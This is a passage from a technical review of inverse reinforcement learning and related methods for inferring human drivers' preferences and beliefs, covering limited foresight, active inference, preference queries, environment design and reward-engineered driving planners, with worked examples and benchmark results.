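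Researchers can set the probabilities in a game, but on a real road they do not know what probability a driver had in mind. A driver might judge overtaking by its average cost but wrongly think that one manoeuvre in ten ends in a near miss. That driver also gives overtaking a cost of 5, and so makes the same choice as the cautious driver who knows the true rate.

### Inferring beliefs along with preferences

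In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with a branch of economics that also infers preferences from sequences of choices. They count the unknowns that arise when beliefs can differ from reality. In the earlier model with 1,000 states and five actions, a driver's beliefs about what follows each action consist of about five million probabilities, but the driver's behaviour gives only 4,000.

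Economists often deal with this by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Driving studies make a similar assumption when they simulate the alternatives with a traffic model and treat the results as what the driver expected. That assumption is wrong for the drivers who overlooked the queue.

Researchers can also infer unknown beliefs from known preferences. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players deciding where to serve. Researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If they also restrict the form of the server's beliefs, they can infer from the serves how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. They can't fix the reward this way for driving, because how drivers trade delay against closeness is what IRL is supposed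 to find out.

In economists' models, people make the best choice given everything they know, and their choices look random only because the researcher has not recorded some of what they know. IRL usually attributes the randomness to the person instead. Rawat and Rust show that both interpretations give the same formula for the probability of each action. Some of the 30 drivers who stayed behind the slow truck may therefore have made no error. They may have seen a car coming up fast in the next lane that the recording missed.

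### Drivers who look only a few seconds ahead

Suppose a lane ends eight seconds ahead, and a driver who plans only three seconds ahead changes lanes late. A model that assumes unlimited foresight has to attribute the delay to something else, such as a dislike of changing lanes. The inferred dislike would then affect its predictions on other roads.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the planning depth change with the situation. They start from AIRL, the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues, and train several policies that share one reward. The policy with depth h adds up the reward over the next h steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything later. A further network, the router, looks at the current state s and gives each depth a probability p(h|s). The predicted probability of an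 action a is then

P(a|s) = Σₕ p(h|s) × πʰ(a|s)

where πʰ is the policy with depth h. The reward and the policies come first, with all depths weighted equally. The researchers then fit the router to the recorded actions.

Kim and colleagues based one of their two tests on data from 47 people who each drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The score rose with the square of the speed, and an episode ended when the driver crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every other car. They kept four of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The depths ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. In the table, accuracy is how often the person took the action the model rated most probable, and a lower negative log-likelihood is better.

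| Model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 62.9% | 4.42 |
| One fixed depth | 65.4% | 2.68 |
| Mixture of depths, constant within an episode | 67.5% | 1.74 |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the state | 71.8% | 1.51 |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 79.4% | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 79.4% | 0.62 |

Varying the depth with the state raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points over a constant mixture of the same policies. This is a fairer comparison than the 8.9-point gain over standard AIRL, because standard AIRL has no router fitted directly to the recorded actions. On the other test, in which 52 people crossed a simulated road on foot, accuracy rose from 54.9 per cent with standard AIRL to 64.7 per cent.

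Behaviour cloning still predicted actions better in both tests, and a simple rule also did so on the highway. Cloning has an advantage here because it is trained to make this kind of prediction. When the models drove whole episodes by themselves, the new method was slightly closer to matching how often each person overtook every car. Its average error was 11.9 percentage points, against 14.1 for cloning and 12.3 for standard AIRL.

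The inferred preferences changed little. On the highway, the rewards from the new method and from standard AIRL had an average correlation of 0.86, about the same as between repeated runs of either method. The better predictions thus seem to come mainly from the more flexible planner, and the usual assumption about foresight may not have distorted the reward much in this task. The inferred planning depths are less reliable than the predictions. How much a person's depth changed near another car was only weakly reproducible across training runs, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28.

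### Active inference

The methods above each add one imperfection to IRL. Active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience, starts with a model of the whole process of perceiving, predicting and acting. An active inference driver has beliefs about the surroundings, which may be wrong, and preferences about what to observe. The driver picks the plan with the lowest "expected free energy". Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, define it for a plan π as

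G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[D(Q(s|o, π) ‖ Q(s|π))]

Here o stands for future observations and s for the future states that produce them. P(o) is a probability distribution that describes the driver's preferences by giving observations the driver likes a high probability. Q(s|π) is the driver's belief about the states before making the observations, and Q(s|o, π) is the belief afterwards. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the belief changes.

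The average of ln P(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, which in practice works much like the reward in IRL. Suppose a driver's preferred speed follows a bell curve around 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.5. Driving at 19 m/s then has a cost of 1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 2 compared with driving at 20. A narrower curve raises the cost of the same deviation, so the width of the curve acts as a weight. The preferences about speed, braking and lane position multiply, and because the logarithm of a product is a sum, their costs add. This part of expected free energy is therefore a sum of weighted features, like the linear costs in earlier sections.

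The average change in belief is the plan's epistemic value, a reward for finding something out. Engström and colleagues give the example of checking the mirror before overtaking. If the driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a car in the next lane, a glance that settles the matter has a value of

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

If the glance is accurate only 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is dark, its value falls to 0.25. If it gives no information, its value is zero. The driver checks the mirror when this value plus any benefit to the later decision exceeds the cost of looking away from the road.

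An ordinary planner that tracks its uncertainty can also learn to check the mirror, because the information improves later decisions. Active inference differs by rewarding the information itself, on the same scale as speed and safety. Engström and colleagues used it to model two situations where information matters a great deal: driving past an object that blocks the view, and dividing attention between the road and a phone.

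### A car-following model learned from recordings

Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, learned both drivers' beliefs and their preferences from data. They used 1,254 trajectories averaging 14 seconds each, or just under five hours of driving, from drone recordings of a 175-metre stretch of highway in China. The model's inputs are the gap to the car ahead, the difference in speed, and how fast the image of that car is growing. It sorts these inputs into 20 categories, predicts how the category will change, and chooses among 15 levels of acceleration.

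Wei and colleagues could not tell from the data whether a driver with a short gap likes short gaps or expects the gap to widen, so they added a term to the fitting that favours beliefs under which the recorded traffic is probable. This is a softer form of rational expectations, in which the fitted beliefs can depart from reality only if that explains the driver's actions sufficiently better. In the fitted model, the most preferred observation is a constant gap of 18 metres.

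They compared the model with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula from earlier sections, and with two cloned policies, one using only the latest observation and the other using the history as well. The two test sets were other drivers in the same lanes and 100 drivers in the lanes going the other way, where traffic was faster and less dense.

The active inference model was the most accurate at predicting a driver's next acceleration in the same lanes. In the new lanes, it was about as good as the cloned policies and better than IDM. When the models controlled a simulated car for a whole trajectory, the simpler cloned policy stayed closest to the human path in both sets of lanes, and the active inference model came second. In the same lanes, all the models' average errors were between 1.8 and 2.8 metres.

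IDM never collided with the car ahead in any test, although Wei and colleagues conclude that their active inference model outperformed it "on all metrics". Their model did collide in the same lanes, and how often depended heavily on the random starting values used in training. Its best training runs had a collision rate of 1 per cent or less. The model has 7,670 parameters, more than either cloned policy, while IDM has six.

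Separating beliefs from preferences makes it possible to correct one without changing the other. In one collision, the simulated driver began to brake correctly, but about three seconds before the impact its estimate of the situation stopped tracking the approaching car. The recordings contained no crashes, so none of the 20 categories fitted what was happening. Wei and colleagues then replaced the learned beliefs about traffic with a simple physics model that assumed the car ahead would keep its speed, and left the learned preferences unchanged. This eliminated all the collisions. However, the simulated paths strayed far from the human ones more often, probably because real cars do not keep a constant speed.

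So the preferences learned in ordinary traffic were still useful close to a crash, but the learned beliefs were not. A cloned policy cannot be repaired this way because it has no separate part that predicts the traffic.

### A model of drivers avoiding collisions

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of how drivers respond when another car does something dangerous. The model includes several human limitations that ordinary IRL leaves out.

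The simulated driver cannot see speeds directly and infers them from how fast the image of the other car grows. For a car straight ahead, that rate is roughly the car's width times the closing speed, divided by the square of the distance. The driver does not notice the growth if it is below 0.00215 radians per second. With the model's car width of 1.72 metres, the closing speed must reach about 4.5 m/s for the driver to notice it at 60 metres, but only about 1.1 m/s at 30 metres.

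The driver also expects others to obey the rules, for example by staying in their lane, and gives up this expectation once they clearly break them. Until then, a plan stays in force while evidence against it builds up:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ

The surprise εₜ is the difference between the best possible pragmatic value and the value of the current plan. When E reaches 1, the driver chooses a new plan from a limited number of candidates. Moving a foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

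In one simulation, a driver is following at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car ahead starts to brake hard. The driver perceives the braking after 0.6 seconds, the surprise reaches the threshold 0.6 seconds later, and changing pedals takes another 0.2 seconds. Standard IRL doesn't model this 1.4-second delay and would have to treat it as a choice to let the gap shrink.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict. They set the parameters by hand to fit the first two rows of the table and then left them unchanged for the last row.

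| Conflict | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Earlier studies of response times, and braking recorded on real roads | Response times and braking strength changed with urgency much as they do in people |
| An oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane | Driving simulator in Leeds, 21 or 22 people for each of three crossing angles | Matched which way people escaped and when most of them crashed |
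| A car turns right on red without giving way | Driving simulator in Guelph, Canada, 26 people for each of two versions | Mostly avoided the car that started from rest and often hit the one that never stopped, as people did |

Most people steered towards the opposite lane when the oncoming car crossed at a steep angle, and towards the shoulder when it crossed at a shallow one. At the middle angle, the car headed straight for them, no escape route was clearly safe, and most of them crashed. The model crashed in 82 per cent of runs at the middle angle and 6 per cent at the shallow one. At the shallow angle, however, it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

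In the right-turn conflict, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, without any further tuning. This is good evidence that the model works beyond the conflicts it was fitted to. But the researchers still had to specify the rule that mattered in the new situation, which was that the turning car should give way. Some of the model's assumptions therefore changed between conflicts even though its parameters didn't, because the researchers implemented only the norms relevant to each conflict, for simplicity and to save computation.

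### Which parts of the model did the work

Schumann and colleagues also removed the mechanisms one at a time while keeping the preferences the same. In the right-turn conflict, the simulated driver avoided all or nearly all collisions when they removed the slow build-up of surprise, the uncertainty about where the other car would go, or the expectation that it would give way. Standard IRL assumes none of these limits, so it would have had to attribute the collisions at least partly to preferences, as with the drivers who overlooked the queue.

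Separating drivers' preferences from their limits is useful because an engineer needs the limits to predict how people drive, but would prefer to plan an automated car's motion with the preferences and without the slow reactions. Some of the limits are sensible, though. Without uncertainty about the oncoming car, the simulated driver swerved early and never crashed, but only because that car never returned to its own lane. If it had, the early swerve could have caused a collision.

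Removing the epistemic value, by contrast, made no significant difference except to response times behind a braking car. In these conflicts, the driver could do little to learn more about the other car. Without the epistemic value, the model is close to ordinary planning under uncertainty, as Schumann and colleagues acknowledge. Their results therefore support the model's account of slow perception, expectations and limited planning more than they support the theory of free energy. The epistemic value may matter more where a driver can look for information, as in the situations that Engström and colleagues studied.

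### Can psychology replace data?

The researchers based the collision model on decades of experiments on human perception and on their own judgement. Of its 26 main parameters, they took 12 from earlier work and tuned 13 by hand. This meant they didn't need a large set of crash recordings, which would have been hard to get because crashes are rare.

Those 13 include most of the preferences. For each time step, braking at 5 m/s² costs 5²/(2 × 0.1²) = 1,250, driving in the oncoming lane costs 1,000 and leaving the road costs 15,000. A collision at 10 m/s costs 10,000. These are hand-set weights on hand-chosen features, with all the risks described in earlier sections. Most of them could change without much effect on the fit, but small changes to the collision cost or moderate changes to λ made the fit substantially worse. The researchers assumed the preferences, whereas an IRL study would try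 to learn them from recordings. The form of the model is also at least as restrictive as a linear cost.

Schumann and colleagues support their approach by testing ADAPT, a neural network that learns to predict trajectories from recorded traffic. It did not capture human behaviour well in the conflict with the oncoming car. They suggest that its training objective was too simple and that its training data contained too few critical situations. A good predictor of ordinary traffic can therefore fail in a rare conflict, but the test covered only one network and one type of conflict. ADAPT also does not infer a cost function, so its failure is not evidence against IRL. A more informative comparison would give an IRL planner the same perception delays and expectations about other drivers as Schumann and colleagues' model, and test whether preferences learned from ordinary traffic work as well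 as those set by hand. The repair by Wei and colleagues suggests that they might.

All three active inference studies have authors from Waymo, which develops automated cars. Four of the collision study's seven authors worked there, and Waymo paid for part of the research at Delft University of Technology. Pending patent applications may cover some of the techniques, according to the paper. The code is public, so other groups can check the results.

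The model is also limited to one other vehicle, which never responds to what the driver does. It uses the same parameters for every simulated driver, so its response times vary less than those of real people. The rule about turning right on red does not apply in much of Europe. The model does not account for how fog, heavy rain or snow affects what drivers can see, so using it in a snowstorm would require measuring or guessing how much later drivers notice a braking car.

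## Can other information stand in for missing demonstrations?

If no car skids in the recorded driving or in the candidate trajectories, the weight on skid risk stays at its starting value, even after a million miles on dry roads. Researchers can instead show people a skid and ask what they think of it.

Suppose a driver watches two simulated clips of a car behind the slow truck on an icy road. In one clip the car follows the truck, and in the other it overtakes and skids. Recordings from dry roads have already given weights of 2.85 on delay and 2 on closeness, so following costs 2.85 and overtaking costs 2 + w, where w is the unknown weight on skid risk. If the driver prefers the first clip and answers without error, then

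2 + w > 2.85, so w > 0.85

That one answer is enough to make a planner follow the truck on ice, whereas the planner with no weight on skid risk overtook. A second comparison can set an upper limit on w. If the truck is slower and following it causes two units of delay, following costs 5.7, and a driver who prefers to overtake must have a w below 3.7.

People also make mistakes. Preference studies usually allow for them with the same exponential formula that maximum-entropy IRL uses for two options:

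P(prefers following) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.85 − w))

If the weight w is 3, its true value, about 90 per cent of people prefer following. If it is 0, only 30 per cent do, so a single answer is weak evidence. If 90 out of 100 people prefer following, the estimate of w is 0.85 + ln 9, or about 3.05, with a standard error of 0.33. Recording 100 such choices on the road could take a million miles of driving.

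### Choosing the questions

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed asking people to compare trajectories when a behaviour is hard to demonstrate, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Their program builds pairs of trajectories and picks the pair for which the person's choice should rule out the most remaining sets of reward weights. In a simulated driving task, this reached the right reward faster than methods that did not choose or build their own comparisons.

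On the icy road, we learn more from a question that splits people evenly than from one on which 90 per cent agree. If the truck causes about 1.75 units of delay, following and overtaking cost the same at the true weight, and 100 answers give a standard error of 0.2 instead of 0.33. But researchers do not know the true weight in advance, so they have to work towards this delay by adjusting each question to earlier answers. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that questions chosen only to reduce uncertainty may be very hard for people to answer. It recommends weighing the information in a correct answer against a person's ability to give one.

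*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) presents a way to shorten the time people wait while the computer works out the next question. In a simple driving simulator, choosing ten varied questions at a time from a prepared pool cut the wait from 36 seconds per question to about three.

They then asked ten people 150 questions each about safe and efficient driving. The reward had four features: distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading and distance to the other car. About 70 answers were enough to produce sensible driving in the one scenario they used. Most people's preferences were very similar, but one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and another treated some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. Few people would drive that way on a real road, so the answers may partly reflect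 how harmless a collision looks on a screen.

Even a choice between two bad trajectories shows which features matter more, so Biyik and colleagues built their pool for the simulated tests from random actions. Comparisons are therefore suitable for emergencies, where every option may be bad. However, some studies discard such answers. *CHOP* (2026), which trains robots to avoid obstacles, has people compare alternative paths overlaid on recorded scenes but leaves out pairs that they label "both bad".

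A comparison yields only one of two answers, whereas a demonstration records a whole sequence of choices. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses demonstrations for a rough estimate and comparisons to refine it. Likewise, in the icy truck example, the answer bounds w so easily only because ordinary driving has already supplied the other two weights.

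Researchers can also learn more from each question by asking for a reason. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) ask people which feature most influenced their choice. If a driver prefers to follow the truck on ice and names the skid as the reason, that answer implies that the skid matters more to them than the unit of delay. If the driver answers without error, this raises the lower limit on w from 0.85 to 2.85.

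In their user study, ten people answered 20 questions with reasons and 20 without. The researchers fitted a reward to each set and had the same people compare the resulting driving in ten new scenes. The participants chose the driving learned from answers with reasons 74 per cent of the time. They were students with at least a year's driving experience, and the simulator had only seven features, so naming the right one was probably easier than in real traffic. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) also asks for reasons and uses the most severe one to set the strength of the preference, so that avoiding a crash counts for more than driving fast.

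None of this helps if the cost function cannot represent what people care about. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used comparisons to train a neural network as an additional feature, which improved predictions of people's answers in a driving scenario. This can make up for a feature that nobody wrote down, but only if the network receives suitable inputs. For example, it cannot learn what a police officer's raised hand means from positions and speeds alone.

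### Choosing where people drive

Researchers can also have people drive in a new situation, for example in a simulator or on a skid pan, instead of asking them about it. The choice of road matters because driving on any one road reveals only some combinations of weights, as in the earlier example with two trucks. Researchers can infer the weight on skid risk only from a road where some of the driver's options would make the car skid.

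In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the next environment by looking for one where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst. Their example is a maze with three goals and patches of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so even unlimited demonstrations would not reveal the other two. With two demonstrations in each of three mazes chosen by their method, they found all three goals.

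In a larger test with continuous movement, every method received 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained a new policy on each learned reward in mazes that had no demonstrations. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert, AIRL scored 71 when the demonstrations came from chosen mazes, 53 when they came from randomly selected ones and 52 when they came from a single maze. Behaviour cloning scored 22. Adding more demonstrations in the single maze did not significantly improve the results.

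For two of the three simulated robots in the study, choosing environments at random worked about as well as choosing them deliberately, or slightly better. For the third, a swimming robot, cloning beat every reward-learning method, apparently because the same movements worked despite changes to gravity and the robot's body.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides the theory that the earlier study lacked. It assumes a linear reward with known features and a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy model. For each environment, it calculates how sensitive the demonstrator's behaviour is to a change in each combination of reward weights. The method first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information about the combinations that previous demonstrations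 revealed least about. After many demonstrations on dry roads, it would pick an icy road if one were available.

They proved that the worst loss in any available environment then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are on the list. An environment outside the list can have an additional error that more demonstrations do not reduce, because it comes from combinations of weights that no listed environment reveals. For example, if every road on the list is dry, the skid weight stays undetermined.

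The table shows results from small artificial environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments, and the researchers measured its largest loss over 1,000 new environments (lower is better). In the "uneven" sets, some training environments were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly varied training sets | Uneven training sets |
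|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after trying each in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Choice by Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

When the training environments were evenly varied, taking them in turn worked almost as well as choosing them. Choosing mattered when many were near-duplicates, as ordinary roads often are. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, actively choosing mazes did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100.

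In the last two rows, cloning transferred better than a reward that IRL learned in a single environment. Whether a cost function will carry over to new roads seems to depend on learning it from varied ones.

Villin and colleagues tested their method in small environments, not on driving. They had to find a separate best policy for each environment, which they could do exactly at that size but which would be much harder for driving. They do mention driving simulators as a case where changing the road conditions is easy compared with collecting demonstrations.

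### Taking over from the car

A supervising driver provides information both by taking control and by leaving the car alone. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats the car's driving as good enough whenever the supervisor does not intervene. An intervention marks the situation as bad, and the supervisor's next actions show how to recover from it, which recordings of ordinary driving rarely show.

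The same reasoning can bound a weight. Suppose a supervisor tolerates any plan whose cost is below some fixed limit. On dry roads, the supervisor lets the car both follow the slow truck and overtake it, so the limit is at least 2.85. On ice, the supervisor takes over as soon as the car starts to overtake, so 2 + w must exceed the limit, which again gives w > 0.85. This conclusion doesn't follow if the supervisor is more nervous on ice and has a lower limit there.

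Spencer and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on a real robot car. It learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of expert control, or a few hundred samples. This doesn't include the time the expert spent watching, which can also be tiring. The expert can correct the car only after it gets into trouble, so learning about skids this way calls for a simulator or a closed track.

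Their method learns how good each action is in each situation, counting its likely consequences, rather than a separate cost function. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method. Whenever a person takes over, it gives the person's action a value of 1 and the car's rejected action a value of −1, then spreads these values to earlier situations through reinforcement learning. This avoids designing a reward, but the learned values depend on the road and traffic where the training took place, so they may transfer poorly, like the values that IQ-Learn estimates.

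### Combining imperfect drivers

Few people drive well in every rare condition. One driver may handle snow well but hesitate at roadworks, while another does the opposite. A maximum-entropy model fitted to their pooled recordings treats common mistakes as preferences.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid assuming a particular pattern of errors. For each demonstrator k, they state a limit εₖ on how far that person's driving falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward r that satisfies

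(best possible total under r) − (demonstrator k's total under r) ≤ εₖ

for all the demonstrators. Each new person can only shrink this set of feasible rewards or leave it unchanged.

Suppose one driver, whose choices cost at most 0.5 more than the best ones, always follows the slow truck on ice. Then 2.85 is at most 2 + w + 0.5, so w is at least 0.35. Suppose another driver, whose choices are also within 0.5 of the best, overtakes the truck that causes two units of delay. Then 2 + w is at most 5.7 + 0.5, so w is at most 4.2. We can therefore conclude that w lies between 0.35 and 4.2 without assuming that either driver is perfect.

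The researchers tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The error of the recovered reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because each shortcut went unused by most demonstrators.

For real drivers, it is hard to know what limit to state, because the limit measures how costly a person's mistakes are, and working that out requires the cost function we are trying to infer. If the limit is too strict, it can exclude the true reward, and if it is too loose, it excludes very little. The researchers suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking the results on separate data. For a rare condition such as ice, that check requires at least some data from that condition, and the method itself still needs somebody to have driven in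 it.

### Turning rules into risk labels

An engineer can write some rules without any demonstrations, such as forbidding trajectories that need more grip than the tyres have or requiring the car to stop when a police officer signals. Preferences that are a matter of degree are harder to put numbers on, such as how much worse it is to pass close to a cyclist than to a parked car.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use rules to say which of two places is riskier, without saying by how much. Their system, DRiF, is a neural network that turns camera and laser-scanner data directly into a planned path. For each moment in the training data, a program samples 300 points on the road and ranks pairs of them. A point where the car and another road user would be at the same time ranks above one where their paths cross at different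 times. That in turn ranks above a point that another road user will merely occupy. If point i is riskier than point j, the training penalty is

max(0, m − (rᵢ − rⱼ))

where r is the predicted risk and m a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the network puts the riskier point at least m above the other.

The researchers tested DRiF on the 220 simulated routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark, against a strong existing model called TransFuser++.

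| Model | Routes completed successfully | Routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++, one frame | 69.09% | 20.45% |
| DRiF, one frame | 67.27% | 25.45% |
| TransFuser++, four frames | 69.09% | 22.73% |
| DRiF, four frames | 75.91% | 15.91% |

With four successive frames as input, DRiF had collisions on 35 routes instead of 50. With a single frame it did worse than the existing model, perhaps because the risk labels depend on where other road users are going, which a single frame barely shows. Training the four-frame network to reproduce numerical risk scores instead of rankings gave a success rate of only 70.45 per cent. This supports using rules to rank risks but not to set their exact size.

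DRiF learns a map of risk to help a network plan and does not infer what drivers want, but the same kind of label could restrict a cost function learned by IRL. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) uses physics to ensure that a learned risk score moves in the right direction when a measurement changes. For a cost function, one such rule might be that a gap of 0.3 seconds is riskier than a gap of one second at the same speeds. That would rule out the neural networks from an earlier section that matched the recordings but assigned the shorter gap a lower cost.

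Hand-written rules can also agree with what people do. *DRIFT* (2026) specifies how risk spreads around vehicles and compares the result with recorded traffic. Its model scored 89 per cent on a measure of how often drivers changed lanes towards areas of lower risk, compared with 82 and 78 per cent for two data-driven risk models. However, those were ordinary lane changes, and DRiF's labels cover only three kinds of conflict with other road users, so neither set of rules would supply a weight for ice.

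### When answers differ from behaviour

A rule or a comparison may describe how people think a car should drive, which can differ from how they drive themselves. In an earlier study, Basu and colleagues found that people thought they wanted an automated car to drive as they do but actually preferred a more defensive one. This favors comparisons over demonstrations for planning an automated car's driving, but demonstrations for predicting other drivers, because a cost function fitted to a preference for defensive driving would predict too little overtaking.

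Answers also depend on what people believe about the car. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on learning from human feedback, uses a pair of clips much like the truck example. In one, a car stays behind a slower car, and in the other it overtakes legally and returns to its lane. Somebody who doubts the car's abilities may prefer the first clip even though the overtaking goes well in the second. The fitted cost function would then penalize closeness, even though the person chose that clip because they distrusted the car.

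People may also be more or less consistent when they answer questions than when they drive. In a pilot study by Basu and colleagues, the estimated consistency β was 1.6 for comparisons alone and 5.65 for comparisons that also asked for a reason. If people judging the icy truck are 3.5 times as consistent as the model assumes, and 90 per cent prefer following, the correct weight on skid risk is 0.85 + ln(9)/3.5, or about 1.5, rather than 3.05. The lower limit of 0.85 is safer, because it depends only on which option most people prefer.

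Simulated scenes introduce their own errors. If a simulator gives icy roads too much grip, a person driving in it may reasonably overtake where a real car would skid, and the fit will underestimate the weight on skidding. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* uses simulated interactions only to supplement recorded ones because the two differ. Real driving on a closed icy track could check the simulator's physics, but drivers may still take more risks there than they would with oncoming traffic.

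### Who thinks of the rare case?

All these methods can fill a gap in the demonstrations only after somebody has noticed it. If the demonstrations lack driving on ice, for example, a researcher has to include ice among the test environments, stage a skid or write a rule about grip.

Computers can do part of this search. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a generator to produce traffic that the current driving policy handles badly, then trains the policy on that traffic. The "preferences" come from the policy's own scores, not from people. In simulated tests, the crash rate was 0.255 after this training and 0.344 after training on replayed traffic. The generator can find awkward movements of other vehicles that nobody had listed, but it varies only how those vehicles move, so it would not produce ice or a police officer's gestures.

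Language models may be better suited to that task, since their training text describes many situations that are rare in driving data. An engineer could ask one which features matter in freezing rain and then test its suggestions with staged comparisons. *Drive My Way* already sets reward parameters from a user's instructions, but that is easier than discovering a feature nobody has mentioned. *RAD-LAD* combines a language model with rules and scores high on interPlan, but that result does not show whether a language model can propose good cost terms.

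A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, could also answer the comparisons in place of people. Biyik and colleagues note that the usual formula for human answers has also worked with answers from such models. These answers are easy to collect, but 100 answers from one model are more likely to share an error than answers from 100 people. If the model underestimates how slippery ice is, it will probably do so every time, and the standard error of 0.33 would greatly overstate the precision of the result.

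## Do current driving systems need a cost function inferred from people?

Many of the strongest planners of 2025 and 2026 learn from a reward that engineers wrote. In the slow truck example, an engineer would choose the weights on delay and closeness directly instead of inferring them from the 100 drivers' choices. The planner then learns, over millions of simulated drives, whatever behavior earns the most reward.

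### Learning to drive from a written reward

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes such a system. The team first trained a policy called DriveRL by reinforcement learning, starting from random behaviour. Scenes from nuPlan supplied the map, the traffic and a goal to reach, but the training never rewarded DriveRL for following the human driver's path. Every fifth of a second, DriveRL receives the reward

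r = h + (1 − d) × (g + q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆ / 110)

where d is 1 if a serious failure has just ended the drive and 0 otherwise.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Collision | −1 |
| h | Leaving the road | −2, adjusted for speed |
| g | Coming within 1.5 metres of the goal | 0.5, once |
| q₁ to q₆ | Crossing lanes, lane centre, kerb, comfort, time to collision, speeding | 0 to 1 each |

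A full drive lasts 110 steps, or 22 seconds, so perfect driving earns 1 from the quality scores. Because the six scores are multiplied, a score of 0.9 on each gives only 0.53, and a single zero makes the product zero. If they were combined in a weighted sum instead, a very comfortable ride could make up for speeding.

Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, which together ran 196,608 simulated scenes at once. DriveRL can also search while driving. It samples up to 64 actions, simulates each for one second, and replaces its usual choice only if another looks better by a set margin.

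The nuPlan benchmark scores driving from 0 to 100 for progress, safety, rule-following and comfort. The table gives averages over three test sets.

| Driver | Other traffic replays its recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| Human drive, replayed | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| DriveRL | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| DriveRL with search | 94.2 | 92.9 |

DriveRL with search averaged 93.57 over both columns, and the replayed human drives averaged 83.1. Most of that gap comes from the last column, where the comparison is unfair to the humans because the other vehicles no longer do what they did in the recording and a replayed car cannot respond to them. In the first column, DriveRL with search leads by three points.

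Human choices still influenced the training, because the goals came from positions that the human driver reached later in the recording. If the driver had moved left to pass the slow truck, the goal might lie in the left lane, so DriveRL would not have to learn from its reward whether passing was worthwhile.

DriveRL needs exact positions for everything around it, so the team trained a second network, DriveZero, to reproduce DriveRL's trajectories from camera images. On the NAVSIM benchmark, a version trained on human trajectories scored 93.92 and one trained on DriveRL's scored 93.61. The second score rose to 94.41 when the training data also included trajectories DriveRL generated for other goals from the same starting point. Human trajectories were therefore slightly better training data for the same goals, but a recording cannot show what the driver would have done on a different route.

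### Planners that predict a rule-based score

NAVSIM runs a planned trajectory through a recorded scene for a few seconds and scores it with rules. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), a post by KE:SAI, the research group behind NAVSIM, explains why distance from the human's trajectory is a poor measure of a plan. Suppose the human drove at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h averages 18.75 metres from the human's position, while one that swerves off the road at full speed averages 0.90 metres. A simplified NAVSIM score gives the slower plan 0.70 and the swerve 0.

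The full score for a scene, in the benchmark's first version, is

NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) / 12

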